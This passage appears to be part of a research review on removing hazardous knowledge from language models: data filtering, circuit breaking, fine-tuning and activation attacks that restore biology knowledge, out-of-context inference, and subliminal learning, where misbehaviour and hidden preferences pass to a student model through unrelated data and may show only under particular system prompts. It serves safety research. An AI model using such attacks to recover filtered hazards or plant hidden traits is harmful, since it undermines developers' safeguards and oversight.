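The second stage reduces these false alarms. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned ModernBERT, a small language model suited to classification, on 198,184 labelled documents. Most of the hazardous examples came from scientific papers, so the team had a language model rewrite many of them as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognize the same material in other kinds of documents. The classifier scores each flagged document in chunks and rejects the document if any chunk scores above a threshold. Building the pipeline and running both stages on all the data took 0.83% of the computation used to train a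 model.

The strong filter deletes every document the keyword list flags, without using the classifier. It removes 8.42% of the documents for pretraining and 9.36% of those for annealing, a final phase with more scientific text and more questions and answers. The weak filter differs only in the annealing phase, where it uses both the keyword list and the classifier and removes 4.96% of the documents. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, 500 billion in pretraining and 50 billion in annealing, so the filtered models had as much training as the unfiltered one.

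### Why multiple choice overstates knowledge

WMDP has 1,273 biology questions with four options each, and a model can answer many of them without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues showed three other language models only the answer options, and the models scored between 50% and 55%.

The team therefore removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly in this way, which left 868. They also used a second format, called cloze, in which the model never sees the options together. It reads the question, and the researchers calculate how probable it finds each answer as a continuation, adjusted for length. The most probable answer counts as the model's choice. It cannot compare the options or rule any out. This format excludes questions that make no sense without a visible list, such as those with the option "Both A and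 C", and 1,076 questions remain. Guessing scores 25% in every column:

| Model | All multiple-choice questions | The 405 guessable ones | The other 868 | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% |

The strongly filtered model seems to keep more than half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing on the full multiple-choice test, but it keeps none in the cloze format. The cloze scores measure knowledge better, but the format is hard. Even the unfiltered model beats guessing by only 11 points in it, so a little remaining knowledge might not show.

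Filtering might also have lowered the scores just by removing practice with exam questions. To check, the team trained the unfiltered and the weakly filtered model on about 99,000 more multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points on the 868 questions, so the gap between them stayed the same. Filtering hardly reduced general knowledge, with MMLU accuracy at 44.9% without filtering, 43.2% with the strong filter and 44.8% with the weak one.

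### Fine-tuning the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the hazardous papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. For comparison, they also attacked unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking. This method trains small additional weight matrices so that hazardous text produces activations at right angles to the original ones, while the activations for harmless text stay the same. A stronger version also trains the model to withstand changes to its activations meant to restore the unwanted behaviour.

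Before the attack, circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions and filtering slightly better on cloze. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles with no special connection to biology, quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores. By the reasoning of the T and V test, circuit breaking had left the knowledge in the weights, while the filtered models had nothing comparable to recover.

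The evidence is less exact on how much the filtered models' scores rose during the attack that trained them on hazardous papers, because *Deep Ignorance* plots the scores as curves and states no final percentages. The paper claims that filtering resisted the attack better than other safeguards did, which does not imply that the models learned nothing from 305 million tokens of relevant text.

Other experiments measured how much fine-tuning a filtered model needs to predict text on the missing subject as well as an unfiltered model does. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia without the articles labelled as biology. The model needed 85 million tokens of biology to match an unfiltered one, compared with 13 million for a model unlearned with RMU. The deleted articles contained about 137 million tokens (3.7%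 of 3.7 billion), so an attacker would have to train the model on roughly 60% as much biology as the filter removed, which is close to teaching the subject from the beginning.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports a much lower figure for medicine. Its filtered model, with about a billion weights, caught up with the unfiltered one after training on only 0.10 million tokens from PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers. The target may have been easy to reach, because the unfiltered model had learned its medicine from educational web pages and was probably not very good at predicting research papers. A filtered model can also lower its loss by picking up the style of such papers without learning much medicine. The questions in *Deep Ignorance* come closer to measuring the knowledge a developer is worried about, but the low figure in *DETER* is a reason not to assume that the figure of 300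 million tokens applies to filtered models in general.

One attack in *Deep Ignorance* was surprisingly effective against the filtered models in the multiple-choice format, where the stronger version of circuit breaking resisted it better. The attack leaves the weights unchanged and adds a disturbance to the activations of five layers while the model reads the prompt. The team optimized one disturbance on 32 questions and applied it to all the others. In the cloze format, the attack failed against the filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that the disturbance brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. This is plausible, because the test excluded only questions that all three models could answer by guessing, without reading the question, so it still includes some that two of the three could guess. Filtering and circuit breaking together resisted this attack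 better than either did alone.

The team had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with wrong facts, then mixed these false versions into the training data for the annealing phase. This brought no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and in several tests the models' scores on hazardous biology rose. The false papers may have familiarized the models with the field's vocabulary, which could make it easier to guess.

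### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A filter that works on whole documents must either discard a long article because of one unwanted paragraph or keep both. A model can learn from the short passages that remain. The developers of GPT-2, an early language model, tried to train it only on English documents, but it learned some French from French phrases in those documents.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore classified every token separately. They chose medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and biology as the neighbouring subject to preserve. To label the tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's activations down into thousands of features, many of which respond to one recognizable topic. They counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of 600 medical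 features, and then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covers all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". They then trained a much smaller classifier to predict these labels.

A developer can filter the labelled tokens in two ways. In ordinary training, a model reads a text x₁, x₂, … and reduces its prediction loss at each position t. Loss masking multiplies each term by a number m_t, which is 0 for medical tokens and 1 for all others:

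−Σ m_t · log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

The model is not trained to predict medical tokens, but they remain in the context it uses to predict later words, so it can still learn something about what they mean. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model learns nothing from the deleted words but has to predict the remaining ones from incomplete text.

Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, and measured the effect on medicine by

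compute slowdown = (compute used to train the filtered model) / (compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same medical loss)

For the largest model, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. The model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model would after less than one seven-thousandth of the training. It scored close to chance on two medical exams and did only slightly worse in biology. When asked about health in ordinary language, the filtered models often gave confident but nonsensical answers, such as that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

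The ratio makes the difference look larger than loss would, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. For example, if loss were proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean about 56% more loss, and a 30-fold slowdown about 19% more. The ratio also rises with model size, which Rathi and Radford take as a sign that filtering works better at larger scales. But it compares each filtered model with an unfiltered baseline that also improves with scale. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with models of up to five billion weights in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They caution that larger models were still better in absolute terms at the subject they were supposed to lack.

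Token removal was also harder to undo. At 1.8 billion weights, a model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much medical text to match the unfiltered model as a model unlearned with RMU did. The factor was 3 for loss masking and 1.5 for document filtering. The document-filtering factor is far below the factor of more than ten in *Deep Ignorance* and the six or seven in Shilov and colleagues' experiment. Filtering was harder to undo than unlearning in all three studies, but the size of the difference varied because they used different subjects, attacks and measures.

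Glarou and Jaggi show that a developer can make relearning even harder by combining filtering with suppression. They trained on filtered text and, after every 50 steps, took one step of gradient ascent on some of the deleted medical documents. Their billion-weight model then needed 2.09 million tokens from PubMed to catch up, compared with 0.23 million after token filtering and 0.10 million after document filtering. Relearning took three times as many tokens as after document filtering in their smallest model, and twenty times as many in their largest. The document-filtered model had never trained on the deleted text, so the extra delay cannot come from removing more of the knowledge gained from that text. Gradient ascent seems to have moved the weights to values from which medicine is harder to learn. On medical questions, the advantage over token filtering had disappeared by the end of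 a longer attack.

### What labelling errors do

A filter's usefulness depends on its labels, and missing even a small share of the material can matter. Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to filter out the Spanish. When they let a few percent of the Spanish stories through, the model's loss on Spanish dropped sharply, so it had learned much of the language from that small share.

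Rathi and Radford tested errors in both directions by flipping the labels of randomly chosen tokens. Their best classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels for 11% of tokens. Raising the error rate slightly above that made filtering much less effective, and further errors did less damage. They worry that the problem could get worse in very large models, which may learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that the filter misses.

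A developer with a poor classifier can lower its threshold so that it deletes more. This removes nearly all of the medical text along with some of everything else. The resulting model is somewhat worse across the board, but a large model can still learn the other subjects from what is left. The labels used to train the classifier can be fairly crude. When Rathi and Radford labelled whole sentences or documents and gave every token the label of the sentence or document it was in, the resulting token classifier was only slightly worse. A large token classifier also outperformed the small one that had supplied its labels, but a document classifier did not.

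It is hard to know in advance how well a classifier will filter. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared six classifiers at Anthropic for finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They lacked labelled documents, so they had a language model write harmful and harmless ones. A large language model with written instructions classified these best, but it was too expensive to run on all the data, so the team used it to check what a smaller, fine-tuned classifier had flagged. Filtering with this combination slightly raised the trained model's score on the WMDP benchmark instead of lowering it. The small classifier worked better alone, perhaps because real training documents differ from synthetic ones.

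Filtering with the small classifier lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, without a significant loss on the harmless tests. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction because the unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above chance and filtering removed 2.9 of those points. The unfiltered model had so little of the tested knowledge that the result is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a capable one. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge.

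Companies rarely publish this much about their filters. OpenAI says it filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biology, from the pretraining data of its 2025 open-weight model (Fortune, *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). *Deep Ignorance* lists several such announcements and notes that none specifies what the company deleted, how much, or how it measured success. O'Brien, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, finds the positive results from *Deep Ignorance* and Anthropic hard to reconcile with negative ones from OpenAI.

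### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Shilov and colleagues propose a way to tolerate missed documents. Their method, Selective Gradient Masking, trains on everything but reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. In the Wikipedia experiment, this part was one of 32 attention heads (units that pass information between tokens) and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer. Training treats three kinds of text differently:

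- Text labelled as biology changes only the reserved weights.
- Text that is certainly about something else passes through the network with the reserved weights switched off, so the rest learns to work without them.
- All other text changes every weight in the ordinary way.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The method helps with missed documents because the network has already begun to store the subject in the reserved part. An unlabelled biology article therefore activates and mainly changes those weights, although the procedure doesn't force this. In the bilingual experiment, one model trained on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. A filter would have missed this text, and the model would have kept what it learned from all of it. After the deletion, the model instead predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens, or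 0.7% as many.

On Wikipedia, the method left the model worse at biology than either of two filters, including a strict one that also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Undoing the method took 92 million tokens of biology text, as many as undoing the strict filter. The method also made the model slightly worse in general, equivalent to losing about 5% of the computing power. That general weakness may explain part of the resistance to relearning. When Shilov and colleagues compared the model with a filtered one that was equally weak in general, the two relearned biology at the same pace in the later stages.

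Roland and colleagues developed the idea into a method that adds a separate group of neurons for each of several subjects, such as virology and nuclear physics. Deleting a group had nearly the same effect as filtering out its subject, at every model size tested from 50 million to five billion weights. When half of the training data had no labels, the method beat filtering. It also lets a developer keep a subject for some users and delete it for others without training a second model. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the results as preliminary and states that the company has not used the method in its production models.

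### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A common objection to filtering is that a model has to know about a dangerous subject to recognize and refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford examined this objection using medicine. They trained their largest models to answer health questions with a one-sentence refusal and other requests normally, then tested them on new questions of both kinds.

The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, but was not noticeably more likely to refuse other requests. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. Document filtering worked poorly because the model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

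Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can learn to refuse by telling familiar words from unfamiliar ones, without understanding the unfamiliar ones. Linear probes support this. They separated medical tokens from others almost as well on the filtered models' activations as on the unfiltered model's, but did worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach a filtered model to refuse all of medicine, but would have trouble teaching it to refuse one branch and discuss another. The probes also show that the model can still recognize the topic even though it knows little about it.

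### Knowledge and tendencies

Filtering works less well on toxic language and other harmful behaviour. It can make a model less toxic in ordinary use, but the effect is not durable. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. After safety training, these models were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts than models trained on unfiltered data. A second team had similar results, and both teams proposed that a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to learn to avoid it.

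O'Brien and colleagues propose a narrower explanation. In their view, filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of the training documents, such as the findings of a particular line of virology research. It works poorly for tendencies such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests, which require no precise knowledge. Writing an insult, for example, requires only fluency. Rathi and Radford's account of refusal fits this view, because a model trained without toxic text has still been trained on nearly all the words that toxic text contains.

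O'Brien and colleagues tested the idea on two of Maini and colleagues' models, one trained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. They tried to make both models comply with harmful requests. Fine-tuning on 3,900 examples of compliance worked almost as well on the filtered model as on the unfiltered one. Prompts that contained examples of compliance worked considerably better on the filtered model than on the unfiltered one.

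This is thin evidence for a general boundary. The two models had only 1.7 billion weights each, and O'Brien and colleagues themselves warn against extending the result to large models. The contrast with biology also rests on experiments that differ in model size, filter, attack and scoring. A fair test would filter a body of facts and a tendency out of the same data and attack the resulting models in the same way. Rathi and Radford place the boundary elsewhere. They expect their results to extend to some tendencies, such as a model's character or inclination to deceive, but have not tested this.

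The results for medicine also suggest that filtering may work even when a topic isn't rare. Medical text is common enough that Glarou and Jaggi's document filter deleted a fifth of their training data, yet Rathi and Radford's filtered models still did little better than guessing on medical exams. Medicine and virology both have a distinctive vocabulary, which lets a classifier find the relevant text. Some practical skills lack this advantage. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of computer security, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge, and lists as an open question whether filtering can remove the attackers' knowledge without removing the defenders'.

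## What a model can still infer or be given after filtering

Even if a filter caught every hazardous document, the missing material could still reach a model in other ways. A user can paste it into the prompt, or the model may infer it from documents that the filter rightly kept. Training data written by another model can also change behaviour in ways that nobody can detect by reading the data.

### Text supplied in the prompt

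O'Brien and colleagues tested how well their filtered models could use supplied text. They had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 papers on hazardous biology. The questions were meant to be answerable from memory by experts, hard for other people, and easy for anyone who had read the abstract. In the closed-book version, the model being tested saw only the question, and in the open-book version it also saw the abstract.

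The filtered models did well on the open-book version, as the unfiltered one did. Filtering kept facts about biology out of the weights but did not affect the ability to read, which is nearly all these questions require. We therefore can't infer from this result whether a filtered model with a search tool could do something harder, such as plan an experiment.

Circuit breaking did block the open-book answers, because it disrupts the activations for hazardous text even when the user has just supplied that text. Filtering alone does not disrupt these activations. O'Brien and colleagues then combined the attacks by fine-tuning the models and also giving them the abstracts. Every defence failed, including filtering and circuit breaking together, probably because fine-tuning undoes circuit breaking and the model can then use the abstracts again.

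A milder version of the same attack puts 16 other questions and their answers before the attacker's target question. Filtering alone gave some protection, circuit breaking gave more, and combining the two made the models robust to the attack.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can give a model a search tool can also search without the model, so the model may add little. That is persuasive for facts that are easy to find and understand, but less so if the model can do something with the text that the user can't, such as reconciling dozens of technical papers. A company that keeps its weights private could even benefit from a filtered model's ability to use information it is given, by connecting the model to a database of sensitive biology for trusted users and withholding the database from everyone else.

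Examples in a prompt can also convey part of a skill that the training data lacked. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained a model with 13 billion weights, called talkie, only on English text from before 1931, when there were no digital computers. They showed it some Python functions and asked for new ones. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places in the alphabet, talkie wrote the function that decodes it, which only required changing a plus sign to a minus sign. All its other correct programs were one line long or similarly close to an example. Models trained on web pages did far better, although the models trained on old text improved slowly with size.

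### Inference from the remaining data

A filter can delete every statement of a fact and still leave clues to it in documents that look harmless. Out-of-context reasoning is inferring something from evidence spread across many training documents when that evidence isn't in the prompt. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) first demonstrated it.

Researchers gave five large cities, including Paris, meaningless labels such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict each one's distance and direction from cities the model knew. A typical example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km, which places the city on a circle around Sydney. A second distance leaves at most two possible locations, and a third usually rules one out, so the examples together identify a city that none of them names. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, to stop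 the model from picking a near neighbour.

Treutlein and colleagues trained ten models in this way, each on 25,225 examples. They asked the models which cities the labels stood for, a question that never appeared in the training data. On average the models gave the right name 56% of the time. They also assigned 57% probability to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. When the researchers put up to 200 examples into the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5 and asked for an immediate answer, it essentially failed. The fine-tuned models had therefore probably worked out the cities during training rather than by recalling the examples when questioned.

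However, GPT-3.5 had already learned where Paris is and what people eat there, so fine-tuning only had to link a new label to that information. A model trained on filtered data would have no such information to link the label to.

In other experiments, models trained on the inputs and outputs of functions with random names could write out the definitions, even for a function as unusual as x + 883, which they had to assemble from parts they had already learned, addition and a number. Other models were trained on the results of individual coin flips. Distinguishing a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time, with 90% confidence, takes at least 122 flips. Yet the probabilities reported by 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models were enough to identify the coin each had trained on. Training can evidently combine evidence from many documents even when the amount in any one of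 them is negligible.

These hidden quantities are all very simple, yet the models inferred them unreliably. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to infer anything complex enough to matter for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, so the ability may grow with scale.

Models have done much worse when they had to combine two separate facts. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, invented people with random birth years and trained models until they knew over 90% of the given facts. They then asked about facts that followed from these. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights:

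| Question and the facts it follows from | Guessing | Facts in separate training texts | Facts side by side in training | Facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Were Y and Z born in the same year? (both birth years) | 50.0% | 50.8% | 51.8% | 100.0% |
| When was Y born? (X's birth year, and that Y shares it) | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 100.0% |
| Were Y and Z born in the same year? (both share X's) | 50.0% | 50.5% | 52.5% | 89.3% |

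The model reasoned easily from facts in its context, but hardly ever from facts stored only in its weights. The same pattern held for harder versions of the questions.

A difference in training may explain why Treutlein and colleagues succeeded where Hu and colleagues did not. A model that has to predict thousands of distances from City 50337 makes smaller errors if it treats the city as Paris, so training rewards the inference. In contrast, a model can learn two birth-year facts perfectly without connecting them. Neither study tested this explanation.

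These failures may understate what models can infer, because the models tested had at most 13 billion weights, far fewer than the strongest models of 2026, and most of the tests required an immediate answer. When Hu and colleagues trained the model to write down both birth years before comparing them, its accuracy rose, although the same approach did not help it retrieve relations between people. Writing out its reasoning may let a model combine facts that it otherwise could not.

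Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, got mixed results from a newer model, GPT-4o. They fine-tuned it on descriptions of three fictional chatbots, without any examples of their conversations. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross gives wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They then gave GPT-4o replies in one of these styles, presented as its own, and asked for its name. It could identify itself as Pangolin but struggled with the other two. It was less likely to give the name Axolotl after seeing Axolotl's replies than before.

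None of these experiments removed a subject from pretraining and then tested the model for it. The filtered biology models come closer. The strongly filtered model scored at chance on the cloze test, which suggests that it had not inferred the answers from the ordinary biology that the filter kept. But the model was small and was given no chance to reason in writing, so there was little reason to expect much inference from it.

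A model that seems to have inferred filtered material may instead have learned it from fragments the filter missed. GPT-2, for example, learned some French from phrases in English documents, as Rathi and Radford recount. Better filtering would remove such fragments, but it would not help against real inference, which draws on documents the developer wants to keep.

### Models trained only on old text

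Researchers train models only on text from before a chosen date to study the past or to test forecasts without hindsight. These models also provide a large test of filtering, because all information about later events should be missing.

*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) states formally what such a model requires. Let τ be the cutoff date and r any text. Let tᵣ(pre) be 1 if r is in the pretraining data and 0 otherwise, and let tᵣ(ift) be the same for instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. Then

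tᵣ = max(tᵣ(pre), tᵣ(ift))

is 0 only if r is missing from both stages. If both stages admit only text dated τ or earlier, tᵣ is 0 for every later text. The condition is about texts and their dates, so it would still hold for a model that inferred a later event from earlier documents. It also relies on the dates being right.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, measured how much leaks through in practice. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They then asked it and several similar models about 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025, all of which a modern model could explain and date correctly. Each question described an event and asked what it was and when it happened. Under the strict criterion, an answer had to give the right year and something correct that was not already in the question.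 The relaxed criterion dropped the year. These are the results for the conversational versions of three models:

| Model and cutoff | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, relaxed | Later events, strict | Later events, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900, 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

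No model leaked more than 0.9% of later events, which for talkie is about nine out of 1,025. Some of these may be lucky guesses, since a model can elaborate plausibly on the description in the question. Low leakage means little if a model can recall few events from any period. TypewriterLM dated and explained only 6.2% of the events before its own cutoff, so it might fail to report a later event even if its training data included it, which makes its leakage figure less informative than talkie's.

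Even so, the test missed some of what talkie had learned. When Levine and colleagues asked who was president of the United States in 1936, the model named Franklin Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws. The 13-billion-weight version also contained some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues blame imperfect filtering. For example, a modern edition can carry the date of the original, and an old book can have a recent introduction or footnotes.

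Luo and colleagues traced the sources of two of TypewriterLM's leaked answers, one about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the other about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Library records sometimes date every volume of a journal by the year the journal began, so volumes printed long after 1913 had passed the date filter. The training data therefore covered both events, and the model did not need to infer them.

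Later training can bring in modern material too. Levine and colleagues used a current model, Claude, to judge talkie's answers and to hold practice conversations with it. After this training, an earlier version of talkie wrote in numbered lists like those in web articles. Luo and colleagues were stricter, accepting a practice answer only if its words came from a historical source passage, apart from a short list of function words such as "the".

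Another check measures how poorly a model predicts descriptions of events, using its loss in bits divided by the text's length in bytes. For talkie, the average rises for events after 1930, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, whereas Luo and colleagues found no such rise in an ordinary modern model. The average can confirm that a cutoff had an effect but cannot reveal a few leaked documents.

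These results show how hard it is to filter perfectly, even by something as simple as a date. They provide less evidence about whether a model can infer what was filtered out, because nobody could have deduced most later events from what people had written by 1913. But a missing scientific fact may follow from others that the filter kept.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A content filter judges a text by its meaning, but in subliminal learning a student model acquires a trait by training on a teacher model's outputs that have nothing to do with the trait. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarizes their main experiment. A system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation) told the teacher that it loved owls, and the teacher then wrote sequences of numbers. The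 researchers filtered out any reference to the trait and fine-tuned a copy of the same model on the sequences. The copy chose the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Teachers fine-tuned to misbehave in many ways also passed on this misbehaviour through numbers, even when the sequences contained no numbers with negative associations.

Gisler and colleagues tested whether a teacher model could pass on a trait through ordinary prose when it had no control over the meaning. They gave the teacher, OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 nano model, a preference for one animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes. A second model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness, and the researchers kept only the closest ones, removing any that mentioned the animal. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases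 and compared it with a copy trained on paraphrases from a teacher without a favourite animal.

The preference for dolphins was 19.1 percentage points higher and the preference for eagles 11.1 points higher. The preferences for elephants and wolves were between two and three points higher, and the difference for owls was not statistically significant. The researchers then had the teacher that preferred dolphins paraphrase insults to dolphins, for example that they are vicious bullies. Its student's preference for dolphins was still 18.1 points higher than the comparison model's. A check found that fewer than 0.5% of the accepted paraphrases had softened the insults, too few to be a likely explanation, though no human judged how faithful the paraphrases were.

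A developer who screened such data for content would find nothing to delete. However, the experiments concern preferences and misbehaviour, not hazardous knowledge. The best hint that facts can be passed on in the same way is a study in which distillation gave the student information about memorized examples it had never seen (cited in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong, 2026).

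### How numbers can carry a preference

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trace most of the effect to a single direction in the model's activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to shift its behaviour. They computed one for each teacher as

v = average over prompts x of [h(trait prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)]

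where h is the activation at a given layer. In their account, the instruction to love cats acts roughly like adding v to the activations. This changes the probability of everything the model might write, including numbers. A student that trains on those numbers can predict them better if its own activations shift in the same direction. Once they have shifted, its answers about animals change too.

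Several interventions support this account. When Blank and colleagues removed v from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the trait. When they replaced the instruction with v, the trait still transferred. Reversing the corresponding shift in a trained student removed over half of the acquired behaviour, so this one direction does not account for all of it.

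The account also explains some failures. For four of sixteen animals, including rabbits and frogs, adding the vector never made the model prefer the animal, and students did not acquire the preference either. The effect usually fails between different models, presumably because the same preference changes their number sequences in different ways. Adding OLMo's own vector for a trait to that model made it worse at predicting numbers that another model, Qwen, had written with the same trait.

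Earlier researchers had looked for the signal in the data. One explanation was that raising the probability of certain numbers also raises the probability of certain animal names. Later work found that the effect survived without those numbers, and located the signal in "divergence tokens", the places where teachers with different preferences would write different things. That finding is compatible with a steering vector, which could cause the teachers to diverge.

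### How fragile the effect is

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, dispute how much any of this matters. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes a weight matrix W₀ and learns a small correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)·BA

Here B has only r columns and A only r rows, so r, called the rank, limits how many independent directions the correction can use. α sets the size of the correction. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks, for example 8 for a love of cats and 64 for a love of eagles. It disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights.

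Subliminal learning also depended on the system prompt. A model fine-tuned at rank 32 with Qwen's usual system prompt named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when given that prompt again, but in only 12.9% when given no system prompt. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to transmit behaviour.

Blank and colleagues likewise observed subliminal learning only with low-rank training (LoRA), so the two teams disagree less about the facts than their titles suggest. If the effect requires LoRA, it should be a smaller problem for pretraining, which changes all the weights, than for fine-tuning on model-written data, though neither team tested pretraining. The results with OpenAI's models don't settle whether LoRA is required, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

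Sensitivity to the prompt is only partly reassuring, because it can also make a trait harder to find. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. The model then named the wolf 97.9% of the time under that prompt, 13.0% of the time without a prompt, and 0.9% of the time under its usual system prompt. A developer who tested it only under the usual prompt would have seen no sign of the preference.

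Testing a student only for its teacher's trait can also be misleading. Zhao and Zhong gave each teacher one of 30 traits and measured how much the probability of each trait rose in the student. In 678 of 900 cases (75.3%), some other trait rose more than the teacher's. For example, a teacher that liked emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald.

### Filtering by influence instead of content

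If reading the data cannot reveal the signal, a developer could try to measure what each example does to the model. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested methods of this kind. The most successful, EK-FAC, estimates the influence of a training example z on an answer q as

influence = g(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(q)

where g(z) and g(q) are the gradients of the loss on the example and on the answer, and H describes how the loss curves around the current weights. A high score means that training on z makes q more likely.

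The method worked well in some cases. For a love of dogs in one Qwen model, the 10% of tokens with the highest scores produced as strong a preference as the whole data set. It worked less well for elephants in the same model. When Weckbecker and colleagues ranked entire number sequences in OLMo, the scores were little better than noise for every animal except dogs. The researchers found no consistent explanation for the differences.

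Masking the divergence tokens was usually more effective, but finding them requires additional teachers with other preferences. EK-FAC requires examples of the unwanted answer. A developer therefore needs some idea of the trait before looking for it, and may not have one if an attacker planted the data. Gisler and colleagues suggest that developers could instead record which model wrote each piece of training data and test that model for unwanted traits.

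## Whether the three cases are one failure

Debiasing, unlearning and filtering have all produced models that passed a test and later yielded what their developers had tried to keep out. These results can look like one failure repeated three times. The argument for that view has four steps:

1. The developer's method aims at a limited test, such as one classifier's accuracy or the probability of certain answers.
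2. A model can pass that test and still contain the information.
3. A stronger reader, applied later, recovers it.
4. Passing the test is therefore no evidence of removal.

With small corrections, the argument fits adversarial debiasing and the older unlearning methods. It fits filtering much less well.

### Training against a limited test

In adversarial debiasing, the test is part of the training, because the encoder's weights change in whatever way raises the adversary's loss. Unlearning objectives work similarly, except that they target the probability of certain text or the activations of one layer. LEACE uses no adversary, but its formula also targets a limited set of classifiers, the linear ones.

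Filtering removes documents before training starts, and the model then learns from the remaining text in the ordinary way. No gradient rewards the model for appearing ignorant, so training doesn't adapt it to the test its developer will use later. Some selection for apparent ignorance is still possible if a developer tries several filters and releases the model with the lowest score on hazardous questions. But choosing among a few models exerts far less selection pressure than thousands of training steps do.

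### Information that passes the test

For debiasing, the example of two numbers and their product already proves that an attribute can be fully present and invisible to every linear reader. The theorem that Reisizadeh and colleagues proved for unlearning is closely related. Suppose a hidden representation encodes a fact along one direction, as a signal with variance s² plus random noise with variance τ², both normally distributed. The representation then contains at least

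½ ln(1 + s²/τ²)

units of information about the fact, while the model's next token reveals at most

ε²s²

where ε measures how unevenly the decoder's scores change when the representation moves along that direction. If s² is three times τ², the first quantity is 0.69, which equals 1 bit. If ε is zero, so is the second. The first bound depends on the layers before the decoder and the second on the decoder's response, so training can silence the output and leave the fact where it was.

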